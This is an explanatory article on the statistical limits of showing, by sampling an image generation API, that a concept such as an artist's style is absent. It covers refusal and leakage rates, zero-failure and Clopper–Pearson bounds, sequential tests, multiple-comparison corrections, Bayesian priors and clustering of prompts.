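# Statistical limits of establishing a concept's absence by sampling an image generation API

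## What an image generation API shows, and what it means to say a concept is absent

An image generation API (application programming interface) lets a customer's program send a written request, the prompt, to a company's servers and get a picture back. Companies often promise that these services will never produce certain things. Sexual images are the usual example; others are the style of a living artist, a copyrighted character and the likeness of a real person. The *concept* is whatever the company says is absent. An outside auditor can only send prompts, look at the results and draw conclusions about the whole service from that sample, because the auditor cannot inspect the model's *weights*, the learned numbers that determine what it draws.

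Suppose a company says it has removed a living painter's style from its model. An auditor sends 300 requests for pictures in that style. The service declines 180 and returns 120 pictures, none of which the auditor finds to be in the style. If the 300 requests were drawn at random from a stated population of requests, this is strong evidence that no more than about 1% of that population yields the style. It is much weaker evidence that a cleverer request would fail, or that the model couldn't produce the style with the company's filters off.

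### From request to image

A filter usually checks the prompt first and may stop the request there. OpenAI's *Image generation*, the developer guide to its GPT Image 2.5 models, states that OpenAI filters all prompts and all generated images.

Many services also have a language model rewrite the prompt before the image model receives it. OpenAI's *Image generation*, a second guide of the same name, describes how this works when a developer makes pictures through a chat model. The chat model revises the prompt automatically, and the caller can read the revision in a field of the response. With xAI's *Image Generation Tool*, the chat model Grok writes the image prompt and returns it for inspection, while developers who want their exact words used can call a separate endpoint. Black Forest Labs' *Generate or edit an image with FLUX.2 [pro]* lists a switch that turns off rewriting, which otherwise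 happens by default.

Rewriting matters to an auditor because the image model may not receive the prompt the auditor wrote. Microsoft's *Prompt transformation* describes one example, the version of OpenAI's DALL-E 3 that Microsoft sold until it retired the model in March 2026. The system rewrote each prompt before filtering it, adding guidance intended to reduce requests for copyrighted characters and public figures. Customers could not turn the rewriting off, and the same prompt could be rewritten differently each time. If an auditor typed a character's name and got a harmless picture, the reason might have been only that the name never reached the image model.

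The model then generates a picture, and the result depends partly on chance. A diffusion model, a common design, starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a picture that fits the prompt is left. Other models build the picture from a sequence of image tokens, which are small coded pieces. OpenAI describes its models before GPT Image 2 this way. With either design, sending the same prompt twice normally gives two different pictures, and one may contain the concept while the other does not. A prompt's *leak probability* is the chance that sending it once returns a picture containing the concept.

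Last, a filter examines the finished picture and may withhold it. When OpenAI blocks a request, the error may include the stage of the block (input, output or, rarely, unknown) and a coarse label such as "violence", but OpenAI does not disclose its classifiers' internal labels and scores. Google publishes numeric codes that distinguish, for instance, a celebrity detected in the prompt from one detected in the picture. Neither company shows the caller the withheld picture, so the auditor cannot check whether the filter classified it correctly.

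### What the caller can control

The caller chooses a model by name. Some names are aliases, and others refer to a dated version, or snapshot. OpenAI's *GPT-Image-2* lists both kinds.

The caller can often loosen or tighten the filters too. OpenAI's `moderation` setting can be `auto` (the default) or `low`, which is less restrictive. Black Forest Labs has a numeric safety tolerance. Google's *Generate content with the Gemini API* lists thresholds from strict blocking to off for sexually explicit content, hate speech, harassment and dangerous content. None of these categories covers an artist's style or a person's likeness, so an auditor testing for either should not assume that loosening the thresholds reveals what the underlying model generates without filters. Where a setting does affect the concept, any rate the auditor measures applies only to that setting, so a clean result under `auto`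 is no evidence about what customers who choose `low` will get.

The control that varies most is the *seed*, a number that fixes the random choices made during generation. Google's older Imagen models came closest to full control. According to Google's *Generate deterministic images*, they always produced the same picture from the same seed and inputs if the caller turned off the watermark. Google then scheduled every Imagen model for shutdown from August 17, 2026, and its *Migrate from Imagen to a Gemini Image model ("Nano Banana")* directs customers to replacements that always add a watermark. For Gemini models, Google promises only a "best effort" to repeat a response when the seed is the same. FLUX.2 [pro] accepts a seed. OpenAI's *Images*, a parameter list covering models up to GPT Image 2, does not include one.

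A reliable seed lets a second person reproduce a finding exactly. Without one, the auditor has to keep the returned file, the full request, the time and the request ID as evidence. Seeds do little to make an exhaustive test possible. Imagen accepted seeds from 1 to 2,147,483,647, so checking every picture that a single prompt could produce would have taken over two billion requests. If a service honours seeds perfectly, sending one prompt 300 times with the same seed yields 300 copies of one observation, which an auditor who forgets about the seed could mistake for 300 separate observations.

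### Three outcomes and two rates

Each completed request ends in one of three ways: the service declines to return an image (a *refusal*), returns an image without the concept, or returns an image with it. A *detector*, which is a person or program, judges whether a returned image contains the concept. For now, we assume the detector is perfect.

The finish code doesn't always show whether a model refused a request. A Gemini model may reply in text that it can't make an unsafe image, and Google marks such a reply with the code STOP, which also marks a normal completion. A script that counts only safety codes will miss these refusals. Google also defines a code, OTHER, for stopping for a reason "not otherwise specified". The auditor should decide how to classify such cases before looking at the data, and report how many there were. Server failures and rate limits interrupt the test but aren't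 decisions about the request, so the auditor can log them and send the request again.

The *refusal rate* is the share of requests that end in refusal, and the *leakage rate* is the share that return an image containing the concept. Both are calculated over all completed requests drawn from a stated *prompt population*, which is a set of possible requests and the weight each one carries. Requesting one image at a time is simplest. If the auditor requests several (OpenAI allows up to ten), a request counts as a leak when any of its images contains the concept, so the resulting rate can't be compared with a rate for single images.

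Leaving refusals out of the denominator can change the result a great deal. Here are two invented services, each of which receives the same 100 requests:

| | Service A | Service B |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 80 | 10 |
| Images without the concept | 18 | 86 |
| Images with the concept | 2 | 4 |
| Refusal rate | 80% | 10% |
| Leakage rate (all requests) | 2% | 4% |
| Share of returned images with the concept | 10% | 4.4% |

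Measured over all requests, A leaks half as often as B. Measured over returned images, A looks more than twice as bad. Neither calculation is wrong, but they answer different questions. Someone who wants to know how often an attempt succeeds needs the leakage rate. Someone who wants to know what the system does once it agrees to draw needs the share of returned images. The two are connected:

leakage rate = (1 − refusal rate) × share of returned images with the concept

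For service A, the leakage rate is 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.02. This low rate depends heavily on the company's filters. If the company relaxed them to refuse only 10% of requests, and the share stayed at 10%, the leakage rate would rise to 9%. It could well rise further, because a filter that works at all tends to stop the requests most likely to leak.

An auditor can unintentionally leave refusals out of the denominator. Google's *Responsible AI and usage guidelines for Imagen* gives the example of a request for four images of which the filter blocks two. If the option to report filtering reasons is off, the response contains the two remaining images and no record of the blocked ones. If one of the two shows the concept, an auditor who counts only returned images gets one in two, although the service attempted four. Even with the option on, some model versions report both blocked images in a single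 entry, so counting entries gives a total of three instead of four.

In the painter's case, the leakage rate in the sample is zero with either denominator, but the evidence is weaker for returned images than for requests. By the usual 95% standard, no leaks in 300 requests is consistent with a rate of up to about 1% of requests, while no leaks in 120 images is consistent with up to about 2.5% of returned images. An auditor who writes "300 images tested" overstates the number of images by a factor of two and a half.

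### Four claims that a company might be making

"Our service can't produce this style" could mean at least four things, and an audit that doesn't pick one is hard to interpret.

Taken literally, saying that a concept is absent means that no request can ever produce it, however the request is worded and however often it is repeated. This *impossibility claim* requires every prompt the service accepts to have a leak probability of exactly zero.

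A more modest claim, the *average claim*, is that the leakage rate over some prompt population is below a threshold. If the prompts have leak probabilities p₁, p₂, … and weights w₁, w₂, … that add up to one, the claim is that w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … is less than, say, 1%. Its meaning depends on the weights, because the same service on the same day can have very different rates for prompts modeled on ordinary customers' requests and for determined attempts to get the style.

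A *worst-case claim* is the claim that no prompt in a stated set has a leak probability above the threshold. This is stronger than an average claim about the same set, because if no prompt leaks more than 1% of the time, the average can't exceed 1% whatever the weights. A low average, however, doesn't rule out a prompt that leaks often. If 999 of 1,000 equally weighted prompts never leak and one leaks half the time, the average is 0.05%, yet anyone who finds that one prompt can get the concept in a couple of tries. A low average may therefore be the wrong basis for reassurance when people can share prompts.

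The last claim, the *erasure claim*, is that the model no longer holds the concept. It is about the model's weights, whereas the other claims are about what the whole service returns after filtering. A service could satisfy a strict worst-case claim even if its model could reproduce the style perfectly, so long as its filters caught every attempt in the stated set.

### Why refuting is easier than proving

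A *witness* is a request together with a returned image that shows the concept. A single witness refutes the impossibility claim because it proves that the API can produce the concept. This holds even if many earlier requests failed or the auditor did not choose the prompt at random.

No number of failed requests can prove that a concept is absent. Suppose the painter's style appears at random in one of every 10,000 requests. The chance that 300 requests all miss it is 0.9999³⁰⁰, or about 97%. A blank result is almost as likely as it would be if the style were really gone, so it is very weak evidence of absence. Sending more requests makes a rate of one in 10,000 easier to detect, but some lower rate will always be compatible with a blank result. OpenAI also accepts prompts of up to 32,000 characters for its GPT Image models, and if the style appears only with wordings outside the population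 the auditor samples from, no number of requests will reveal it.

A witness is less decisive against the other claims. One leak in 300 requests is compatible with an average claim of "below 1%". It also doesn't refute a worst-case claim with the same threshold, because it shows only that one prompt's leak probability is above zero. To show that the probability is above 1%, the auditor would have to send the same prompt many more times.

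How strongly a witness counts against the erasure claim depends on how the auditor got it. If the auditor uploaded one of the painter's pictures and asked for another like it, the style may have come from the upload. Some services can also search the web. For example, xAI lets Grok write an image prompt from what it finds online, so a detailed description of the style could reach the image model from outside. A witness produced from a short text prompt, without an upload or a search, is much better evidence that the weights still hold the style.

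Refusals don't support the erasure claim. Suppose two services block any prompt containing the painter's name, and one runs a model that never saw the painter's work while the other runs a model that could forge it. Both give the same refusal because the filter acts before either model draws anything. The refusal is equally likely under both hypotheses, so it can't favour one over the other. If the service stopped the 180 refused requests in the painter's case at the prompt check, those refusals are no evidence of what the model can or can't paint, and 18,000 more wouldn't help. A block on the finished picture counts, if anything, against erasure, because it suggests that the model drew something the filter took for forbidden content. However, the filter may have been mistaken, and the auditor can't see the picture to check.

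The 120 returned pictures are only weak evidence of erasure. A rewriting step may have removed the painter's name from the prompt, or the company may have trained the model to avoid the style when the prompt names the painter, without removing its ability to produce that style.

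## How many queries bound a rate when nothing is found

An audit that finds nothing still gives an upper bound on how often the concept appears. The calculation assumes a fixed prompt population, a service that doesn't change during the test, a perfect detector and independent draws. Draws are independent if the auditor picks each prompt at random according to the population's weights, sends it once, and lets no result influence the next pick. Generating many images from a few prompts breaks independence, so the sample gives less information than the same number of independent draws.

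Under these conditions, every request has the same chance of returning the concept, which is the leakage rate, p. This is true even if some prompts leak half the time and others never do, because the random choice of prompt averages over them.

### The zero-failure bound

If one request leaks with probability p, the chance that n requests in a row all come back clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The auditor chooses α, the acceptable risk of a misleading clean result, which is 5% for a 95% bound, and sets the two equal:

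(1 − p)ⁿ = α

Solving for n gives the number of clean requests that an auditor needs to bound the rate at p:

n = ln α / ln(1 − p)

For a rate of 1%, dividing ln 0.05 (−2.996) by ln 0.99 (−0.01005) gives 298.1, so the auditor needs 299 requests. A service that leaks 1% of the time has a 4.95% chance of producing no leak in 299 requests, and the chance is smaller for a service that leaks more often.

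Solving for p instead gives an upper confidence bound of 1 − α^(1/n) after n clean requests. For the 300 requests in the painter's case, the bound is 0.99%.

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so the 95% bound is about 2.996/n, or roughly 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. At 99% confidence the numerator is 4.6. The rule became well known in medicine, where Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, addressed it to surgeons reporting series of operations with no deaths or complications. They recommend it for samples above 30. In smaller samples it gives a slightly higher, and so more cautious, figure than the exact formula. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), a paper on testing AI evaluation systems, reports an exact bound of 13.9% for no events in 20 trials, where the rule of three gives 15%.

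The 95% means that if many auditors used this method on many services, at least 95% of their bounds would be at or above the true rate. To conclude that this particular service has a 95% probability of leaking less than 1% of the time, an auditor would also need to assume how likely different rates were before the test.

The bound is an upper limit on the rate, not an estimate of it. Suppose an auditor sends 300 requests to one service and 3,000 to another, and finds no leaks from either. The bounds are 1% and 0.1%, but the auditor has no evidence that the first service leaks more. For such comparisons, Quigley, Revie and Dawson, in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, propose 2/(5n) as a best guess, which is 0.13% for the painter's 300 requests. They also warn that combining several upper bounds makes the result more pessimistic. In the painter's case, multiplying the upper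 bound on the share of requests that return a picture (about 45%) by the upper bound on the share of those pictures in the style (2.5%) gives 1.1%, which is looser than the 0.99% from counting leaks over all requests.

### Sample sizes and costs

Google released its Nano Banana 2.1 model in October 2026 at $0.0336 for a standard "1K" picture, according to ASCII.jp's *グーグル、画像生成AI「Nano Banana 2.1」発表 画像出力料金およそ半額* (2026). The costs below are based on that price and one paid picture per request, and they exclude the charge for prompt text.

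| Rate to rule out | Clean requests, 95% | Cost | Clean requests, 99% | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | $10 | 459 | $15 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | $101 | 4,603 | $155 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | $1,007 | 46,050 | $1,547 |
| 1 in a million | 2,995,731 | $100,657 | 4,605,168 | $154,734 |

An auditor who can pay for about 54% more queries can move from 95% to 99% confidence, but ruling out a rate ten times lower takes ten times as many queries.

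OpenAI lists a square GPT Image 2 picture at $0.006 in low quality and $0.211 in high quality, so 2,995 requests cost $18 or $632. Results from low-quality pictures may not apply to high-quality ones, which may show a style more clearly. OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists the newer GPT Image 2.6 models at $30 per million image output tokens but gives no price per picture, so an auditor would need to run a small pilot to find the cost per picture. Google offers a 50% discount for requests sent in batches.

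Reviewing the images also takes time. At five seconds each, a person would need about 42 hours to review 30,000 images and about two years of full-time work to review three million. For the lowest rates, the auditor will therefore need an automatic detector, and its errors will affect the result.

Existing tests of language models are mostly too small to rule out a failure rate of 0.1%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) reviewed eight widely used sets of test prompts. Seven were large enough to rule out a rate of 1%, but even the largest, with 2,100 prompts, fell short of the 2,995 needed for 0.1%. A model that fails on 0.1% of prompts would have about a 12% chance of passing all 2,100.

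### When some requests leak

The same reasoning works when the auditor finds a few leaks. If k of n requests leak, the upper bound U is the rate at which a result this good or better would have a probability of only α:

Σ C(n, i) Uⁱ (1 − U)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = α, summing over i from 0 to k

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the n requests leak. This is the Clopper–Pearson bound, often called "exact" because it uses the binomial distribution directly. With k = 0 it reduces to the zero-failure bound. In a spreadsheet, BETA.INV(0.95, k+1, n−k) gives the 95% bound.

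| Leaks found | 95% upper bound after 300 requests | Requests needed for a bound of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99% | 299 |
| 1 | 1.57% | 473 |
| 2 | 2.08% | 628 |
| 3 | 2.56% | 773 |

If one of the painter's 300 requests had returned a picture in the style, the bound on the rate would have risen only from 0.99% to 1.57%. Cook (2023) makes the same point in *First time seeing a rare event*, using a slightly different method. The first event in N trials raises the simple estimate of the rate from zero to 1/N, an infinite relative increase, but it raises the top of the 95% interval only from 3/N to about 4.7/N.

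*CORE-RL* (2026), a paper on certifying the reliability of trained control policies, points out that the required sample grows quickly as the observed rate approaches the threshold. To bound the leak rate at 1%, an audit needs 299 requests if none leak, but roughly 27,000 if about 0.9% do.

An auditor should also check whether a published interval is one-sided or two-sided. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported harmful responses on four of 328 prompts. The two-sided 95% interval runs from 0.33% to 3.09%. Because it allows a 2.5% error at each end, its upper limit is higher than the one-sided 95% bound for the same data, which is about 2.8%. For zero leaks, software that prints a two-sided interval will give an upper limit of roughly 3.7/n. Both kinds of interval are valid, but two auditors with identical data can seem to disagree if one reports a one-sided bound and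 the other a two-sided interval.

### Bounding a refusal rate

Some companies promise that a service refuses every request of a certain kind. The auditor can test this with the same arithmetic by counting each request the service does not refuse as a failure. If the service refuses all of 299 randomly drawn requests, the failure rate is at most 1% at 95% confidence, so the refusal rate is at least 99%. If it refuses 2,998 out of 3,000, the Clopper–Pearson bound on the failure rate is 0.21%, so the refusal rate is at least 99.79%.

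This test needs no image detector. With OpenAI's image models, for instance, a script can count errors with the code `moderation_blocked`. A bound on the shortfall is also a bound on the leakage rate, because a request can leak only if the service answers it. A bound on the leakage rate doesn't bound the shortfall, because a service might answer every request with a harmless picture, and its refusal and leakage rates would then both be zero.

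### Giving a good service a fair chance to pass

The sample sizes in the table limit the chance that a bad service passes by luck, but not the chance that a good service fails by luck, which needs a separate calculation.

An auditor with a threshold of 0.1% might send 2,995 requests and pass the service only if none leak. A service with a true leakage rate of 0.01%, a tenth of the threshold, would still fail this audit 26% of the time (1 − 0.9999²⁹⁹⁵). To have a 95% chance of passing, it would need a rate of about one in 58,000, which is about 58 times lower than the threshold.

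The solution is to send more requests and allow one or two leaks. Under each plan below, a service that leaks at a rate of 0.1% or more has at most a 5% chance of passing.

| Leaks allowed | Requests | Cost | Chance of failing a service at 0.01% | Chance of failing a service at 0.05% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | $101 | 26% | 78% |
| 1 | 4,742 | $159 | 8% | 69% |
| 2 | 6,294 | $211 | 3% | 61% |

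At this price, an extra $110 cuts the chance of wrongly failing the better service from 26% to 3%. The last column shows that a service at half the permitted rate will usually fail under any of the three plans, because telling 0.05% from 0.1% takes a much larger sample. A company that agrees to a threshold should therefore aim for a rate well below it. An auditor who reports a failure should explain that the test did not establish a rate below 0.1%, which does not mean the rate is above 0.1%.

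Allowing leaks makes a report less credible. A finding of two pictures in the painter's style, with a rate below 0.1%, supports a claim about the average, but the painter can cite both pictures as evidence that the model still produces the style. Allowing any leaks makes no sense for a claim that the model cannot produce the style, because a single such picture refutes it.

### Looking at the results before the end

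The auditor must choose the number of requests and the number of leaks allowed before seeing any results. Suppose an auditor plans 2,995 requests, finds a leak, and decides to continue to 4,742, where one leak is allowed. If a second leak turns up, the auditor continues to 6,294, where two are allowed. Each bound is correct by itself, but a service with a true rate of exactly 0.1% now has three chances to pass. The probability that it passes is about 9%, rather than the 5% the auditor would report. If the auditor kept adding requests and checking the results indefinitely, the service would eventually pass.

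Starting over after a leak is worse, because an auditor who discards the sample and draws a new one, up to three samples in total, gives the same service a 14% chance of passing.

As long as no request has leaked, the auditor can recalculate the bound after every request and stop at any point without invalidating it. The bound can fall below the true rate during a clean run only if the run is so long that a service with that rate had at most a 5% chance of producing it. The website Decision Science News simulated tests that stop halfway to the first defect and found that nearly all the upper bounds were above the true rate. The bound can become unreliable when an auditor changes the plan in response to a leak.

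Stopping at the first leak causes a different error if the auditor then reports the observed rate. With a true rate of 0.1%, the first leak comes at request 1,000 on average, but sometimes it comes at request 20, and the auditor reports 5%. Over many audits, the reported rate averages about seven times the true rate. The witness is still valid, but the auditor should report it without a rate.

One remedy is a fixed plan, written down and preferably published in advance. Kaur recommends registering the categories, the rate the test should detect, the sampling method and the criteria for a decision. *CORE-RL* instead suggests increasing sampling only while early results indicate that the system could still pass. That saves money but invalidates ordinary Clopper–Pearson bounds, so the auditor needs a sequential method, which allows for repeated looks at the data.

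The sequential probability ratio test lets the auditor check the result after every request and stop whenever the budget runs out. Suppose the threshold is 1% and the auditor hopes the true rate is nearer 0.1%. The score starts at 1. Each clean request multiplies it by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009, and each leak multiplies it by 0.1%/1%, or 0.1. The service passes if the score ever reaches 20. If the true rate is 1%, the expected score stays at 1 after every request, so the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20. At higher rates the expected score shrinks, so the risk of wrongly passing the service is still at most 5%.

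A clean service passes this test after 332 requests, compared with 299 under the fixed plan. Passing takes 587 requests in total with one leak and 842 with two, compared with 473 and 628 under the fixed plan. An auditor who can't predict how many leaks will appear may find the extra requests worthwhile.

A cruder method is to divide the 5% among the planned looks. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) compares a purpose-built sequential bound with this kind of division over 3,000 steps. In the zero-leak formula, dividing 5% by 3,000 replaces the 3 in the rule of three with 11, so the auditor needs almost four times as many requests. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) likewise concludes that such corrections raise the required sample by only a small factor. The rarity of the event matters far more. The same paper calculates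 that certifying a failure rate of one in a billion by sampling alone would take about three billion clean runs.

### Testing many concepts at once

Companies rarely promise to exclude just one artist. Suppose an auditor tests 200 artists' styles with 299 requests each and publishes a list of the styles that showed no leaks, labeled "below 1%". If 40 of the styles actually leak 1% of the time, each has about a 5% chance of showing no leaks. On average, two of the 40 will be listed by mistake, and there is an 87% chance that at least one will be.

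The usual remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error by the number of claims. For 200 artists, α becomes 0.05/200, or 0.025% per artist. The required sample is then ln 0.00025 / ln 0.99, which rounds up to 826 requests per artist:

| Plan for 200 artists, each below 1% | Requests per artist | Total requests | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 299 | 59,800 | $2,009 |
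| Bonferroni correction | 826 | 165,200 | $5,551 |

With the correction, the chance of *any* mistake on the list is at most 5%. The correction makes the error limit for each artist 200 times stricter but less than triples the cost, because the sample size grows only with the logarithm of 1/α. The same guarantee at a threshold of 0.1% takes 8,290 requests per artist and costs about $56,000. The total permitted error doesn't have to be divided equally. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026), which faces the same problem with several kinds of critical error, requires only that the auditor fix the shares in advance and that they add up to no more than the total.

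The auditor needs no correction if they will make only one claim, that *all* 200 styles are below 1%, and will make it only if every style comes back clean. In that case, 299 requests per style are enough, because any style at 1% or above would have at least a 95% chance of showing up and blocking the claim. But almost no service could pass this test. Even if every style leaked at only 0.01%, a hundredth of the threshold, the chance of 59,800 clean requests would be about 0.25%.

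Pooling the artists takes far fewer requests but bounds only their average rate, not the rate for each artist. If an auditor draws one of the 200 artists at random for each request, 299 clean requests in total bound the average at 1%. Most artists would get only one or two requests. A style that comes back every time would add only half a percentage point to the average, so the average could be below 1% even if the API always reproduced one artist's style.

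### Bayesian bounds and the choice of prior

Many readers want to know the probability that the leakage rate is below 1%, given this clean result. A Bayesian analysis can provide it, unlike a confidence bound. The analysis starts from a *prior*, a probability distribution describing what someone believed about the rate before the test, and updates it with the data.

The usual prior is a beta distribution, Beta(*a*, *b*), which is roughly equivalent to having already seen *a* + *b* requests, of which *a* leaked. After *n* clean requests, it becomes Beta(*a*, *b* + *n*). The 95th percentile of this new distribution is an upper bound on the rate that holds with 95% probability if the prior was reasonable.

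The choice among vague priors matters a lot when the data contain no leaks, but hardly at all when they contain many. For 300 clean requests, the uniform prior Beta(1, 1), which treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely, gives a bound of 0.99%. The Jeffreys prior, Beta(½, ½), another standard choice for assuming little, gives 0.64%. As the prior's parameters a and b shrink toward zero, so does the bound, however few requests the auditor has sent.

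Jovanovic and Levy argued in 1997 for priors with a = 1 and b of at least 1. The uniform prior (b = 1) is the most cautious of these and gives a bound of about 3/(n + 1), nearly identical to the rule of three. Someone with good reason to expect a low rate can raise b, which lowers the bound to about 3/(n + b). With these priors, an auditor can say that the rate has a 95% probability of being below the bound, which is how most readers already interpret the rule of three.

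Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, object that fixing a = 1 is arbitrary, and that if supposedly neutral priors disagree, none of them is neutral. The uniform and Jeffreys priors both put half their probability on rates above 50%, which is implausible for a rare event. Winkler et al. prefer a prior based on what is already known. In their example, an old X-ray contrast agent caused serious reactions in 0.15% of patients, and a new one had caused none in 167. The rule of three gives a bound of 1.8%. A prior centered on the old agent's rate, with a 95% chance that the new rate was below 0.75%, gives a bound of 0.11%.

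They also argue that a cautious estimate can cause harm when it is used in a later calculation. The newborn daughter of one of the three tested positive for a rare metabolic disorder, the first positive after about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the rule-of-three bound as the test's false-positive rate gave a 1.8% chance that she had the disorder. Using the average of the updated distribution, with a prior based on expert advice, gave 5.3%. The first figure was lower because the bound overstated the false-positive rate.

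Winkler and colleagues are right about decisions made by one person or organization with real prior knowledge, but in a public audit the company and its critics don't share a prior. Suppose the company's engineers think their filter deserves a Beta(1, 9999) prior, as if they had already seen almost 10,000 clean requests. Their bound is 0.03% before the auditor sends anything, and 300 clean requests barely change it, so the result would mostly reflect the company's confidence in its own filter. The confidence bound is a better headline figure, provided that the auditor also publishes the exact numbers of requests and leaks so that readers can apply their own priors. Companies often leave out such numbers. In nine public disclosures about leading AI models, Kaur found only one result that gave both an exact count of harmful outcomes and an exact total.

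Readers who don't want to choose a full prior can compare two leakage rates. A clean run of 299 requests has a 5% chance of occurring at a rate of 1% and a 22% chance at 0.5%, so it favors the lower rate by a factor of only 4.5. Kaur calculates that shifting the odds between these rates tenfold takes 458 clean trials, and a hundredfold takes 915. A regulator who starts with even odds and considers approving an unsafe system 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay would need the 915 trials.

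A Bayesian can also estimate the probability that the concept is completely absent by reserving part of the prior for a rate of exactly zero. The result depends mostly on how the rest of the prior is spread over nonzero rates. Suppose the auditor gives a rate of zero a 50% prior probability. If the other 50% is spread evenly over rates from 0% to 100%, 300 clean requests raise the probability of absence to 99.7%. If it is all placed on a rate of one in 10,000, the same 300 requests raise the probability of absence to only 50.7%.

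## Random images and repeated prompts

The calculations so far assume that the auditor draws a new prompt for every request. Many audits instead use a short list of prompts and generate many images from each. The result then depends on both which prompts happened to be on the list and which images the service happened to generate from each one.

If q(x) is the leak probability of prompt x, the leakage rate p is the weighted average of q(x) over the prompt population. Repeating one prompt helps estimate that prompt's q(x), but p also depends on the prompts the auditor didn't send.

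### Clearing a single prompt

A prompt that produces the concept in half of its images still has an even chance of giving a first image without it. The auditor can bound q(x) with the zero-failure formula, counting only images generated from prompt x with different seeds.

| Clean images from one prompt | 95% upper bound on its leak probability |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
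| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

One clean image therefore rules out only the prompts that leak almost every time.

In *Weeding Out Bad Seeds*, Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026) measured how misleading a first image can be. They tested nine methods of suppressing nudity in Stable Diffusion 1.4, an open image model. For each method, they ran 200 prompts from a nudity benchmark, first with one fixed seed and then with 20 random ones. With the ESD method, 28 prompts produced nudity on the fixed seed. The other 172 did not, but 7% of the images they produced on the random seeds contained nudity. That share was 55% for the least effective method and 70% for the unmodified model.

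Komaei Koma and colleagues say that fixed-seed tests create a "safety illusion". That is true of individual prompts, but the fixed seed gave a fairly accurate average failure rate. ESD failed on 14% of prompts with the fixed seed and on 12.75% of the 4,000 images with random seeds. Testing one image per prompt can give a good estimate of the overall leakage rate, but it can't show that any particular prompt is safe.

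Language models have the same problem. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that testing each prompt once misclassified 7.6% of prompts, and recommended at least three responses per prompt, or at least ten before deciding whether to deploy a model. Ten responses may be enough to establish how a model usually responds, but they are too few to rule out occasional leaks, since a prompt that leaks a quarter of the time has about a 6% chance of producing ten responses without a leak.

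Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024) proposed the Clopper–Pearson bound for this purpose in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*. They tested a version of the language model Llama 2 that other researchers had trained to forget the Harry Potter books. The model appeared to have forgotten them when it always chose its most likely next word. But it gave some correct answers when it sampled words according to their probabilities, as deployed models usually do, and the upper bound on leakage was above 10% for 38% of the questions. These bounds apply only to the exact questions tested. *Certifying Concept Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) covers a continuous range of inputs around a concept, but its method needs the model's weights.

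### Why 3,000 images can be worth only 98

Suppose an auditor draws 50 prompts at random from the population of requests for the painter's style, generates 60 images from each, and finds the style in none of the 3,000. The auditor can calculate a 95% upper bound on the leakage rate in at least three ways, which give 0.1%, 5.8% and 3%.

Counting all 3,000 images as independent tests gives an upper bound of 0.1% on the leakage rate, which is too low. If 2% of the prompts in the population always returned the style and the rest never did, the leakage rate would be 2%, or 20 times the bound. A random sample of 50 prompts would still have a 36% chance of missing every leaking prompt (0.98⁵⁰), and generating 6,000 images per prompt instead of 60 wouldn't reduce that chance.

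The 0.1% is, however, a valid bound on the average leak probability of *these 50 prompts*. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, makes the same distinction for tests of language models. Conclusions about a specific set of questions need to allow only for random variation in the answers, but generalizing to other questions also requires allowing for the choice of questions.

The second calculation treats each prompt as a single observation, which counts as a leak if any of its 60 images shows the style. With 50 clean observations, the upper bound on the chance that a randomly drawn prompt leaks at least once in 60 tries is 5.8%. A prompt is at least as likely to leak in 60 tries as in one, so the same bound applies to the leakage rate. The auditor needs to assume that the 50 prompts were drawn independently from the population, but doesn't need to assume anything about how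 similar the images from one prompt are.

The third calculation falls between these two and depends on the *within-prompt correlation*, ρ (rho), which is the variance of q(x) across prompts divided by p(1 − p). It is 0 if all prompts have the same leak probability and 1 if every prompt leaks either always or never. When leaks are rare, ρ is roughly the chance that a prompt that has just leaked will leak again on the next try, so at ρ = 0.5, leaking prompts tend to leak about half the time.

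When an auditor takes m images from each prompt, correlation multiplies the variance of the estimated rate by the *design effect*:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

The formula comes from household surveys, where neighbors tend to resemble each other. *Old and new cluster designs in emergency field surveys* uses it to show why smaller clusters lose less precision. With 60 images per prompt and ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 59 × 0.5 = 30.5. The 3,000 images then provide about as much information as 98 independent ones (3,000/30.5), and the zero-failure bound for 98 images is 3%.

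The shortcut of putting a variance formula into a zero-failure bound gives nearly the same answer as a direct calculation. Suppose some prompts leak half the time and the others never do, which makes ρ about 0.5. Sixty images from a leaking prompt would almost certainly include a leak, so 50 clean prompts limit the share of leaking prompts to 5.8%. The leakage rate is half that, at most 2.9%. This is close to the worst case for ρ = 0.5. If the leak probabilities instead follow a beta distribution with the same ρ, the bound is only about 1.3%.

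### Choosing ρ when nothing leaks

An auditor can't estimate ρ from a sample that contains no leaks. All 60 images from every prompt were clean, so the auditor can't tell whether leaks, if there are any, come from a few prompts or from all of them.

The usual correction for clustered data also fails when the sample contains no leaks. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends clustered standard errors for language-model tests whose questions come in related groups. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one, so the test gave only as much information as about a ninth as many independent questions. But the formula uses the differences between individual results and their average. With no leaks, those differences are all zero, and software that applies the formula will report a leakage rate of 0% with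 no uncertainty.

An honest alternative is to report the bound for several values of ρ. For the 50 prompts with 60 images each, the bounds are:

| Assumed ρ | Equivalent independent images | 95% upper bound on the leakage rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 0.10% |
| 0.1 | 435 | 0.69% |
| 0.25 | 190 | 1.6% |
| 0.5 | 98 | 3.0% |
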